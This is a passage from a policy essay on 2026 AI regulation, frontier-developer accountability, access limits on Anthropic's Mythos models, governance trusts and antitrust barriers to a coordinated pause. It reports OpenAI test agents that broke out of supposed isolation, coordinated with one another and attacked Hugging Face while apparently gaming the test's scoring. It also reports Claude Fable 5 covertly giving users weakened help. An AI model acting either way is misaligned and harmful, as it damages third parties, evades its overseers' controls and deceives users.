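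The bill has not become law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI bill might reach the House floor in December. Democrats then won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported on 1 December that Trahan was reworking the bill and might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January.

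Trahan and Obernolte's July version would stop states from imposing their own duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's new version would override only the weaker state laws. The difference affects competition because several state rules can impose several sets of fixed costs where a national rule would impose one, and those costs are hardest on companies with little revenue. But a weak national rule that also blocked stronger state rules could leave the public with less accountability than before. In June, 203 state lawmakers signed a letter opposing a three-year freeze on state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

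### Amodei's proposal for mandatory testing

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had supported transparency laws as a first step, and his company helped to pass those in California, New York and Illinois. In June 2026, he explained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* why he now wanted more. He argued that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have produced useless paperwork. He had seen this in Anthropic's own voluntary safety policy, where requirements of little importance could take up 95% of the effort. He thought the cyber capabilities of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had since shown that the danger was real.

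He proposed treating frontier models somewhat like aircraft. A qualified third party would have to test every model above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that presented an unacceptable risk. This power would cover only those four risks, with safeguards against political favouritism. A public agency could do the testing, or the government could authorise and inspect private testers.

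Ball and Ramakrishnan's criticism of SB 1047 also applies here, because the trigger is computing power. A small model that runs for a long time on each problem might be exempt from a test that a larger, less capable model had to pass.

Two months later, in an exchange on X with the investor Gavin Baker, Amodei rejected the idea that regulation necessarily concentrates power. He wrote that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow the frontier companies and help smaller rivals. As evidence, he said that SB 53 and SB 1047 completely exempted companies below certain levels of revenue or training cost, and that Anthropic wanted stricter tests for frontier models than for less advanced ones.

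He somewhat overstated the exemption. SB 53 requires even a small frontier developer to publish basic information about a new model and report serious incidents, although only large developers face its fines. His broader point is still reasonable, because if a test delays the leading model by a month but doesn't delay the follower's, the follower has an extra month to catch up.

But the advantage ends once the follower catches up and faces the full cost, as it would under the approval agency proposed in *Certified Safe*. Amodei also has an obvious commercial interest in how these rules are designed. That does not make him wrong, but it recalls Wilson's suspicion of the trust organiser George Perkins.

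### Sacks's objections: queues and fixed costs

David Sacks, an investor who had been President Trump's AI adviser, called the idea "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, describes two of his complaints. Sacks says models would wait in long queues for approval while Chinese developers faced no such delay. He also says strict rules would suit Anthropic, because it could comply easily and start-ups could not, and he calls this regulatory capture.

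Fixed costs are the simpler problem to measure. Suppose a law requires an outside audit that costs every developer $5 million a year, but exempts those with revenue below $500 million:

| Annual revenue | Audit cost with the exemption | Share of revenue | Share of revenue without the exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20m | None | 0% | 25% |
| $490m | None | 0% | 1.02% |
| $510m | $5m | 0.98% | 0.98% |
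| $50bn | $5m | 0.01% | 0.01% |

The exemption removes the worst case, the start-up that would have to spend a quarter of its revenue on an audit, but the incumbent keeps its advantage over a company that has just crossed the threshold. That company's audit takes a share of revenue almost 100 times as large as the incumbent's. The incumbent might need a longer audit because it is larger, but even if its audit cost ten times as much, it would spend only 0.1% of its revenue.

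A company whose revenue grew from $490 million to $510 million would spend a quarter of the extra $20 million on the audit. A law could soften this by phasing in the duties or charging a fee proportional to revenue. The FRONTIER Act would give a company only 90 days to comply after it qualified as large.

Still, a cost of 1% of revenue is unlikely to determine which companies reach the frontier. The FRONTIER Act's large developers would have spent an average of at least $333 million a year on AI, so a $5 million audit would add at most 1.5% to their spending. The audit could take a much larger share of their revenue, which might be as low as $17 million a year. But a company with so little revenue would already depend on investors, and investors who can finance its research can probably finance the audit too.

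Real audits might cost much more or less than $5 million. One investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gives a partial idea of the cost. METR examined how OpenAI's models came to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, the work used about $400,000 in credits for OpenAI's models, excluding salaries.

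A testing delay does not favour larger developers in the way a fixed fee does. Suppose a new model would raise a developer's revenue by 20%, and testing delays its release by a month. A developer with annual revenue of $510 million loses $8.5 million, which is more than the audit costs, and one with $50 billion loses about $833 million. Each loses 1.7% of its annual revenue. However, the larger company can wait more easily and may have other new products to sell in the meantime.

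A deadline can limit how long developers wait for a review. A bill from Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, would have the National Security Agency (NSA) review models before release. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the agency would have 30 days and could extend the review by another 30. If it missed the deadline, the developer could release the model, so an understaffed agency might let through a model it had not finished testing.

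Kahn replied to Sacks that San Francisco regulates restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them, though he accepted that large chains probably find it easier to comply. The comparison helps to show that regulation and competition can coexist, but losing one of five frontier developers would matter much more than losing a few restaurants out of thousands.

### Developers who publish their weights

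Revenue thresholds help independent developers that publish their weights, because free downloads bring in little money. They do less for open-weight models from large companies. Xiaomi, for example, would count as large because of its phone sales if it trained a model above the computing limit and the law applied to it. The European law excuses many open models from some paperwork, but not those with systemic risk.

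The FRONTIER Act would treat publishing an existing model's weights as a significant change if doing so called for a new risk assessment. The developer would then have to publish a fresh report but would not need permission. The bill is less clear about a start-up that adapts another developer's open model. Because it counts the computing power used in the original training as well as in later changes, the start-up might arguably become a frontier developer without having trained a large model itself. Given its size, it would have only the basic duties.

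Once a model's weights are public, the power to reverse its release is of little use, and the developer may never learn about incidents involving other people's copies. A careful tester would therefore have to be sure the model was safe before publication and consider what it could do if somebody removed its safeguards. An open-weight model could easily fail a test that an equally capable closed model would pass.

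Amodei wants to allow open-weight models but test them more strictly as they approach the frontier. This places little burden on their developers while the models remain some months behind. If an open-weight model caught up, it would face the strictest tests just when it became most useful to customers who wanted an alternative to the leading companies.

### Private certifiers and California's SB 813

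Many of these proposals need someone to judge the developers, and governments have few people who can. In 2025 Ball suggested that a government commission should authorise private bodies to write safety standards and certify developers against them. Developers could choose whether to take part, and those certified would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by people who misused their models. The commission could withdraw a careless certifier's licence.

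Private bodies can pay higher salaries than a public agency and change their methods faster, but they depend on the companies they judge. If several certifiers compete for customers, a developer can choose the most lenient. This problem is worse when there are only a few frontier developers, because a certifier with four possible clients cannot easily afford to lose one. Fewer developers may be easier to watch, as proponents of the accountability argument claim, but each also has more influence over a private watcher. METR's investigation shows how such dependence can arise. OpenAI provided the $400,000 in credits for free, and METR used a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack.

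Gottheimer prefers public testing for another reason, saying that outside organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. The NSA could compare a model's abilities with secret knowledge of real cyberattacks. But a government tester can be biased too, and a security agency explains itself to the public less readily than most agencies do.

California's SB 813 was originally close to Ball's design. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* describes an earlier version in which a certificate might have protected a developer in court. Governor Gavin Newsom signed a weaker version on 9 September 2026. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls it a voluntary framework. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets up a system for the state to approve "independent verification organizations".

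A companion law, AB 1405, will require anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with California law to register with the state. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) gives 1 January 2029 as the date for the register. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone who, within the past year, was responsible at the audited company for the subject under review. OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, feared that California's standards would conflict with national and international ones.

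Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor, but an audit can help reduce a company's liability for harm, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. The scheme could therefore favour incumbents even though it is voluntary. A company with $50 billion in revenue can easily afford a $5 million audit to gain this legal advantage. A start-up with $20 million in revenue probably cannot, and exempting it from compulsory audits would not remove this disadvantage.

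On 18 September Newsom ordered officials to move some of the deadlines forward by about a year. His order also raises the possibility of placing the verification organisations inside frontier companies, much as the NRC stations inspectors at reactors. The verifiers would need some power over the companies to act on what they learned there.

### Whether these laws change who holds power

SB 53 mainly changes what the public and the state learn. It also adds a sanction by letting California's attorney general sue a large developer that breaks its own published framework. That meets Bovens's definition of accountability and improves on a voluntary promise. But the developer writes the framework and can change it later if it publishes its reasons. Having more developers would not obviously have produced a stricter standard, since each would still write its own framework.

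The European rules give the regulator more power, because the Commission can demand information, order changes and impose fines large enough to matter even to the largest company. SB 813 creates assessors, but no developer has to submit to them. Amodei's proposal and the FRONTIER Act would go further by letting the government stop a release. The FRONTIER Act would also limit the government, since the Secretary would have to justify an emergency order at a hearing if the developer asked for one, and the developer could challenge the order in court. These limits at least partly answer Pettit's concern about who controls the protector.

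These laws satisfy only part of the accountability argument, which also requires economic duties. A developer could comply with all these American laws and still double its prices, buy a promising competitor, or cut off a business that depended on its model. The thresholds may spare small rivals the cost of safety rules, but they do not reduce the power a large developer already has over its customers.

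The power to stop a model would matter only if officials were willing to use it. Under the FRONTIER Act, they would have to act against one of perhaps five companies, and hospitals, banks and the government might rely on its models. The NRC let the Davis-Besse reactor keep running even though it had clearer evidence of danger and broader powers than these officials would have.

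## AI developers deciding who may use their strongest models

While Congress debated whether officials should be able to stop the release of a dangerous model, developers were already withholding some models on their own authority. In 2026 Anthropic, and later OpenAI, kept the capabilities most useful to hackers from most of their customers. Both companies had serious competitors, so their decisions help show whether competition alone makes developers accountable for how they decide who may use their models.

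### Who received Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of technology and security companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, its most advanced model (Nolan, 2026), but did not release it to the public. The model was unusually good at finding software flaws, which is useful both to people who repair software and to people who attack it. Anthropic wanted the scheme, called Project Glasswing, to give the repairers a head start.

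Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names 11 launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

Anthropic chose the members. According to its documentation, which the software vendor WaveSpeedAI quoted, access was by invitation only and there was no way to sign up.

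In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, its cybersecurity programme. Many of them work in power, water, healthcare and communications. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), the Financial Times reported that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also got access. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on each partner's software could be catastrophic, and for most partners it could affect more than 100 million people. New members had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

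This is a sensible way to choose if the aim is to protect as many people as possible, because fixing a widely used program protects all its users, including those who have never heard of Mythos. According to Anthropic, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. But the criterion favours large organisations over their smaller competitors.

### Who could challenge Anthropic's choices

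The US government could influence who got access, and did so twice. In late April the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give 120 companies access to Mythos, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). The reason was reportedly a shortage of computing power, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). Anthropic denied that computing power was a constraint and said it was discussing additional members with the government. It announced the larger expansion about a month later. Officials evidently had some influence, but they used it in private, so excluded companies could not see the arguments or reply to them.

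The second intervention was much more drastic. On 9 June, Anthropic released a new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards that blocked dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards and went only to vetted partners. Three days later, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order did not cover Americans. Anthropic still disabled both models for everyone to be sure of complying. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 for some US organisations with the government's approval.

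Losing two flagship products overnight hurts a company far more than the $1 million maximum fine under SB 53. But a sanction is only one part of accountability as Bovens defines it. Anthropic had no public hearing to explain its conduct, and the government gave little explanation for its own actions. Pettit's worry about a protector who answers to nobody applies to the government as much as to the company.

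By December 2026, Anthropic had replaced invitations with published rules for security work. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three levels of access:

| Level | Who may apply | Work it permits | Approved users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming suspected flaws | No default limit | Two days |
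| Red Team | Organisations | Authorised simulated attacks and the tools for them | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Organisations that test systems such as power grids | The riskiest authorised tests | Up to 25 | None, because the US government takes part in the review |

Applicants now know what evidence they need, which is much fairer than an invitation list. A small testing firm without an industry accreditation, for example, can qualify for the middle level if it has been registered for a year, employs two certified testers, has public information about its services and can document recent work for a client. But an applicant whom Anthropic refuses can only reapply, after seven days. Anthropic may also withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. The programme offers no appeal to anyone outside the company.

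Anthropic has a commercial interest in some of these decisions. A security company that wants to build the model into a product must get separate approval for each product, and cannot yet offer one that lets customers prompt the model themselves. Anthropic sells its own security product, Claude Security, which runs on the latest Mythos model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic therefore decides whether its competitors in the security business may use the same model. Every refusal may have good safety reasons, but structural separation is meant to remove this conflict of interest.

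### OpenAI's limits on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI faced a similar choice in September 2026. In *Path to Astra*, it named GPT-6 Astra its first model to reach "Critical", a level on the company's own scale of cyber risk. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities. The more widely released version refuses advanced cyber requests, but OpenAI said it would expand access and loosen restrictions through a programme called Daybreak.

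Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the public, so even people who wanted help with a spreadsheet could not use it. OpenAI's approach, like Anthropic's later division between Fable and Mythos, restricts ordinary customers much less. But both companies set their own thresholds and chose who could go beyond the public version. A security team that Anthropic turned away in the autumn could apply to OpenAI, but that would not get it an independent review of Anthropic's refusal.

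### Could a defensive coalition become a cartel?

Project Glasswing also raised a problem that does not arise when one company withholds a product, because the project's members shared information with one another and some of them were competitors. Madhavi Singh argued in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication on competition policy, that this sharing could violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American law against agreements that restrain trade.

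Singh has two main concerns. Companies that exchange technical information and best practices may start to behave alike in the market, and the Justice Department has said that exchanging information can be illegal even without price fixing. The coalition could also amount to a collective refusal to deal with outsiders. Google could use Mythos to secure its browser while rival browser makers waited, and the coalition included CrowdStrike but not smaller security companies. Singh found it unclear how anyone had decided which companies ran critical infrastructure, since Meta and Oracle were missing.

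The concern about information sharing is stronger than the concern about a collective boycott. Anthropic says that its partners share information and best practices. A collective boycott, however, requires an agreement to exclude others, and a company acting alone is usually free to choose its customers. Singh offers no evidence that Google or CrowdStrike had any say in who else got access. If Anthropic chose the companies by itself, those it excluded would have a harder case under Section 1, even though the effect on them would be the same.

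Singh proposes that the members ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it intends to challenge a planned collaboration. The department could use the review to limit what members share, how long their exclusive access lasts and what they may use the model for. It could also examine whether security required such tight restrictions. The department handled such requests quickly during the Covid-19 pandemic, when medical suppliers wanted to work together.

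Such a review would make the coalition answer to an outside body, but companies have to request it, and a favourable letter does not rule out a later lawsuit. Antitrust lawyers would also need help from people who test models to judge whether Anthropic's fears were justified. Singh is right to be wary of taking those fears on trust, because OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019 over dangers that proved smaller than it had feared.

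Singh also points to plans for a centre under the Department of Homeland Security where AI companies could exchange information about threats. This would reduce the need for a private coalition to share warnings, but it would not determine who gets to use the model that finds the flaws.

### The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

The release of Fable 5 on 9 June started a separate dispute about who could use the model to build other AI models. Anthropic described the policy in the model's system card, a long document on its tests and safeguards, and Willison (2026) quoted the original passage in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you’ll never know*. When someone asked for help with frontier model development, such as designing AI chips or the infrastructure for a large training run, Fable 5 would give less effective help without telling them. It might do this by altering the user's prompt,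 adjusting the model's internal activity as it wrote, or slightly changing its weights.

Anthropic estimated that the policy would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than one in a thousand organisations. These figures are reassuring for ordinary programmers, but they are weak evidence of the effect on competition, because very few organisations are trying to build a frontier model.

The secrecy also weakened the protection that competition normally offers. A customer who is refused can go to another developer, but one who gets a subtly worse answer may blame the problem or themselves and keep paying.

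Dean Ball, who co-wrote the Carnegie paper on regulating companies, called the hidden degradation "shockingly hostile". He also wrote that it greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety "has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs" (Fortune, 2026). Ball, who had just proposed rules for frontier developers, was arguing that conduct like this makes honest safety arguments harder to believe, which is slightly different from accusing Anthropic of acting to suppress competition.

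Anthropic reversed the decision within two days. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff", according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026), whose list of changes is dated 11 June, states that Fable 5 would no longer give covertly weakened answers. Instead, in Anthropic's apps, an older model would take over the request and the user would see a notice. Software developers who connected to the model directly would get a refusal with a reason.

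The restriction itself stayed, as Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* and The Next Web (2026) both noted. Anthropic said it worried about speeding up other developers, who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards, though it was unsure how serious this risk was. It added that its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, and admitted that it had favoured broad coverage over precision to launch sooner. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, had complained that the model was giving it worse help with running AI models efficiently on chips.

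Anthropic's explanation is plausible, but its rule doesn't fit that explanation well. The safeguard is triggered by the subject of a request, so it treats a rival with excellent precautions the same as a reckless one. A rule designed only for safety would presumably let a developer qualify by showing that its precautions were good enough, much as a security team can qualify for Mythos.

Jeremy Howard, who runs the research group fast.ai, pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for its own frontier research. He argued that a company that wants to slow AI progress should instead bar itself from such research and let everyone else use the model, which he thought would stop the frontier from advancing. However, a competitor could use the model to build a better one. His objection is more convincing as a complaint about power, because Anthropic's policy slowed its competitors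 but not Anthropic itself. AT&T had likewise required a protective device for other companies' equipment but not for its own.

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, made a more basic objection in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. He wrote that the main problem was that Anthropic "assumed the decision was theirs to make," more than that it had decided badly. A company that controls access to frontier models may come to see itself as governing the technology as well as building it. An apology does not resolve this objection, which is almost exactly Pettit's complaint about the doorkeeper.

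Konwinski wants a research commons, a large open institution much like the non-profits that Asawa and Gonzalez propose. He accepts that it would not match the budgets of the largest companies, but hopes that scarcity would push it towards new methods. The commons could train independent experts who might judge a policy like Anthropic's. But if it built a model as good at hacking as Mythos, it would have to decide who could use the model, and somebody would have to hold the commons to account for that decision.

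### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has an internal body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, that is supposed to keep the company to its mission. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes how Anthropic added the trust to its structure as a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh the public's interests against those of shareholders. Anthropic gave the best reason for adding it, which is that the corporate form does not make directors directly accountable to the public. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a sufficient stake can sue directors for striking the wrong balance.

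The trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. It holds a special share that lets it elect four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's report on the company's 19 November stock market listing, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It can also remove the directors it elects. It cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, but a majority of the board ordinarily could.

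The seven co-founders hold another special share. It carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors, so public shareholders cannot outvote the founders even by voting together. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each continuing founder gets one vote on how to use the share. The share lets the founders resist investors who want the company to take more risks for profit, but also investors who might want it to take fewer.

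The trust's independence has limits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's prospectus, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that Anthropic is using an exemption from stock exchange rules to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the board's nominating committee.

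The trust has appointed directors and given advice, but it is not publicly known to have removed a director or reversed a decision about a model. Managers may never have seriously disappointed it, they may anticipate its objections, or the trust may be weak. An outsider cannot tell which. Any director who wanted to delay an important model would face considerable pressure. By the time of its listing, Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, with nearly $70 billion due within a year.

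### OpenAI's foundation and the attorneys general

OpenAI began as a charity, and this gave public officials a role in its governance that they do not have in Anthropic's. When it reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation in October 2025, it needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, not to oppose the change. They extracted conditions. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, published hers in a statement that month:

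| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the company's directors | The trust appoints four of seven; the founders can decide the rest | The foundation, the charity that controls the company |
| Who can remove them | The trust can remove those it elected | The foundation |
| Who can halt a release for safety reasons | The company's board and managers | They can, and so can the foundation's safety committee |
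| Public officials with a special role | None | The two attorneys general |

OpenAI's directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide safety and security issues. The safety committee can stop a release even if the model meets the company's own risk standards. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board. OpenAI must also notify Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings before making significant changes to its governance.

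On paper this is a stronger check than Anthropic's, because it gives one committee clear power over releases and lets public officials monitor the arrangement. However, the foundation's board and the company's board have mostly the same members, so directors who approve a release on one board are unlikely to criticize it severely on the other.

A formal power to remove a chief executive can also fail, as it did at OpenAI. In November 2023 the charity's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board. Microsoft's offer made the staff's threat credible, so in this case the presence of another firm helped a chief executive escape accountability.

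The safety committee's new powers have not had a comparable public test. Neither the committee nor Anthropic's trust is publicly known to have overruled managers on a release.

### Whether more rivals would have made a difference

Anthropic had several competitors at the frontier when it chose the members of Project Glasswing. None of them could make Anthropic explain why it had refused someone access, and none had an obvious reason to try. Some were also not very independent of Anthropic. Google develops competing models, but it was also a launch partner and owned a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. Amazon, another launch partner, had a stake of similar value.

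Outside pressure in the Fable 5 dispute forced Anthropic to be open about the restriction, but not to drop it or let anyone else review it. The pressure came mostly from angry researchers rather than from a competitor's better offer.

These episodes do not show what would have happened if several companies had already had models as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. In June, Anthropic expected many others to reach that level within 6 to 12 months. Astra arrived in September, and in October Anthropic began letting individual researchers apply to use its Mythos models. Mythos 5.2 now costs $8 per million input tokens, against $25 for Mythos Preview. Competition may have encouraged both the wider access and the lower price. But Anthropic had already said in June that it wanted to widen access, and the newer model may be cheaper to run.

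If more developers offered the strongest models, a rejected security team would have more places to apply, and each developer might be more careful to justify its refusals. Developers might also compete by asking applicants fewer questions.

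## The 2026 request for an antitrust exemption and the White House Accord

A developer that withholds a dangerous model alone may lose its customers to a less careful rival. In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that frontier developers slow down together, but American antitrust law may forbid such an agreement. Antitrust officials were suspicious because competitors who agree to hold back their products usually want to raise prices. The White House then published a voluntary accord that left supervision mostly to the companies. By the end of November, Amodei was asking Congress to impose legal duties.

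### The Hugging Face breach and Amodei's proposal

Before the summer, Anthropic's research institute wrote that the company expected to slow or pause development if its competitors verifiably did the same, according to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, an analysis by Felstead (2026), a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk. An open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" followed in July.

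The same month, OpenAI was using hacking problems to test AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

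In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) accepted that the attack had hurt nobody and done little economic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. METR's findings do not establish this forecast. He also worried that AI had begun to speed up AI development.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, frontier developers would give outside evaluators the same sort of access that employees have. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei warned that some useful forms of coordination between companies were "legally challenging, and will require government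 support".

Some senators had already tried to remove the legal obstacle. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that they had at one stage secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in that year's defence policy bill. Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed it. Congress passes a defence bill every year, so adding a provision to it is a convenient way to pass something that might not survive alone. But a few lines in a very long bill get little public debate, which is a poor start for an arrangement that depends on the public trusting competitors to cooperate.

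Sam Altman and Elon Musk welcomed Amodei's essay, but Karpf (2026) was less impressed. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he agreed that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but he asked who should set the pace and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei had written that coordinated pacing would give developers time without their losing their commercial advantage. He meant this as reassurance, but the anti-monopoly camp wants leading companies to risk losing that advantage.

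### What antitrust law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the law that Madhavi Singh thought Project Glasswing might violate, applies in two main ways. Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal per se, meaning that they condemn the agreement without asking what good it might do. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason:

1. The person suing must show that the agreement substantially harms competition.
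2. The companies may reply that it also helps competition, for example by making a better product possible.
3. The person suing can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit.

The benefits in the second step must be benefits to competition, as the Supreme Court made clear in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from bidding against one another on price, so a client had to choose an engineer before discussing the fee. The society argued that low prices would lead to bad engineering, and that people might die when a bridge or building failed. The Court rejected this argument as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

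Companies can therefore argue in court that their agreement helps customers compare the safety of different models. They probably can't argue that competition makes them careless and that the public is safer with less of it, although this is a large part of the case for pacing.

Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers than to engineers, because the possible harm from AI is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from the developers. But people on a collapsing bridge usually haven't hired the engineer either, so the distinction rests largely on the scale of the harm, and a company would be taking a legal risk by relying on it.

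### Sharing a warning and agreeing on a test

Suppose a developer discovers a series of prompts that makes its model help with a chemical weapon, suspects that the same prompts work on a competitor's model, and warns the competitor. Neither company has agreed to sell less or charge more, so a court would almost certainly apply the rule of reason and find little harm. The engineers' case would not be an obstacle, because the companies have no loss of competition to justify.

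A 2014 statement by the two antitrust agencies already gives some reassurance about technical warnings of this kind. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 goes further and exempts the exchange of cyber-threat indicators from antitrust law. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) finds some merit in the view that this wording covers AI safety research, but would prefer Congress to say so expressly.

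The companies would still have to be careful about what else they included in the warning. If it revealed what an unreleased model could do and when its developer planned to sell it, the competitor might change its own plans.

A common test is a slightly harder case. OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025, but only those already public. Felstead suggests they may have avoided unreleased models for fear of antitrust trouble. If several developers agreed on one test and published the scores, customers could compare products more easily, a benefit that the rule of reason recognises. Even in the engineers' case, the Court accepted that a profession's ethical rules can sometimes promote competition.

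The danger is that established companies write a test that suits their own products. In the 1980s, American makers of steel conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires, filled a fire-safety association's meeting with their own supporters and voted to keep plastic conduit out of its code. The Supreme Court held that antitrust law applied to them. An AI test could have a similar effect if it passed only models that their developers could withdraw, since every open-weight model would then fail, including harmless ones.

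The companies' promises about how they will use the results also matter. A common test becomes an agreement to restrict output if they all promise not to sell a model that scores badly. If each company instead decides for itself whether to sell such a model, customers and regulators can judge its decision.

### Delaying a model together

Felstead describes the most detailed scheme for a joint delay, which Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett worked out. Under their scheme, developers test their models for dangerous abilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop developing similar models. They investigate the danger, find a way to reduce it, and resume work once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

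The antitrust risk would depend on how the scheme is set up. If each developer decides alone whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but also little reason to expect the others to stop. A formal agreement might be illegal per se. Developers could instead each sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and order the pauses. Felstead thinks this is easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still delay another company's product. The features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating, are also strong evidence of an agreement.

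An example with invented profits shows why both safety advocates and antitrust lawyers have a point. Two developers each have a new model ready:

| | Developer B releases now | Developer B waits |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A releases now | A earns $10bn, B earns $10bn | A earns $13bn, B earns $6bn |
| Developer A waits | A earns $6bn, B earns $13bn | A earns $11bn, B earns $11bn |

Each company earns more by releasing its new model, whatever the other does. An agreement lets both wait, which is what safety advocates want. But each also earns $1 billion more when both wait than when both release, because they can keep selling their old models without paying for a launch. They would gain that billion even if the new models were perfectly safe, so a judge couldn't tell from the agreement alone why they signed it. If waiting together left each with only $9 billion, signing would be much better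 evidence that they cared about safety.

Plaintiffs who win a private antitrust case ordinarily receive three times their losses, so customers who had lost $500 million could collect $1.5 billion. State attorneys general can also sue, regardless of the federal government's position. A company might well give up a lawful collaboration to avoid spending years proving that it was lawful.

Congress has reduced these risks for joint research. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying ventures under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss. But it does not cover agreements that restrict output, so it would not cover a pause. Felstead suggests amending it to allow restrictions that respond to a specific danger, through a public, time-limited process that is open to review.

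He thinks the cleanest solution would be a law ordering developers to stop when a model crosses a set threshold. Companies that obey a law are not conspiring, so the antitrust problem would mostly disappear. Developers would also have to satisfy an official, as the accountability argument requires, whereas an exemption would let them decide when to stop.

### How antitrust officials replied

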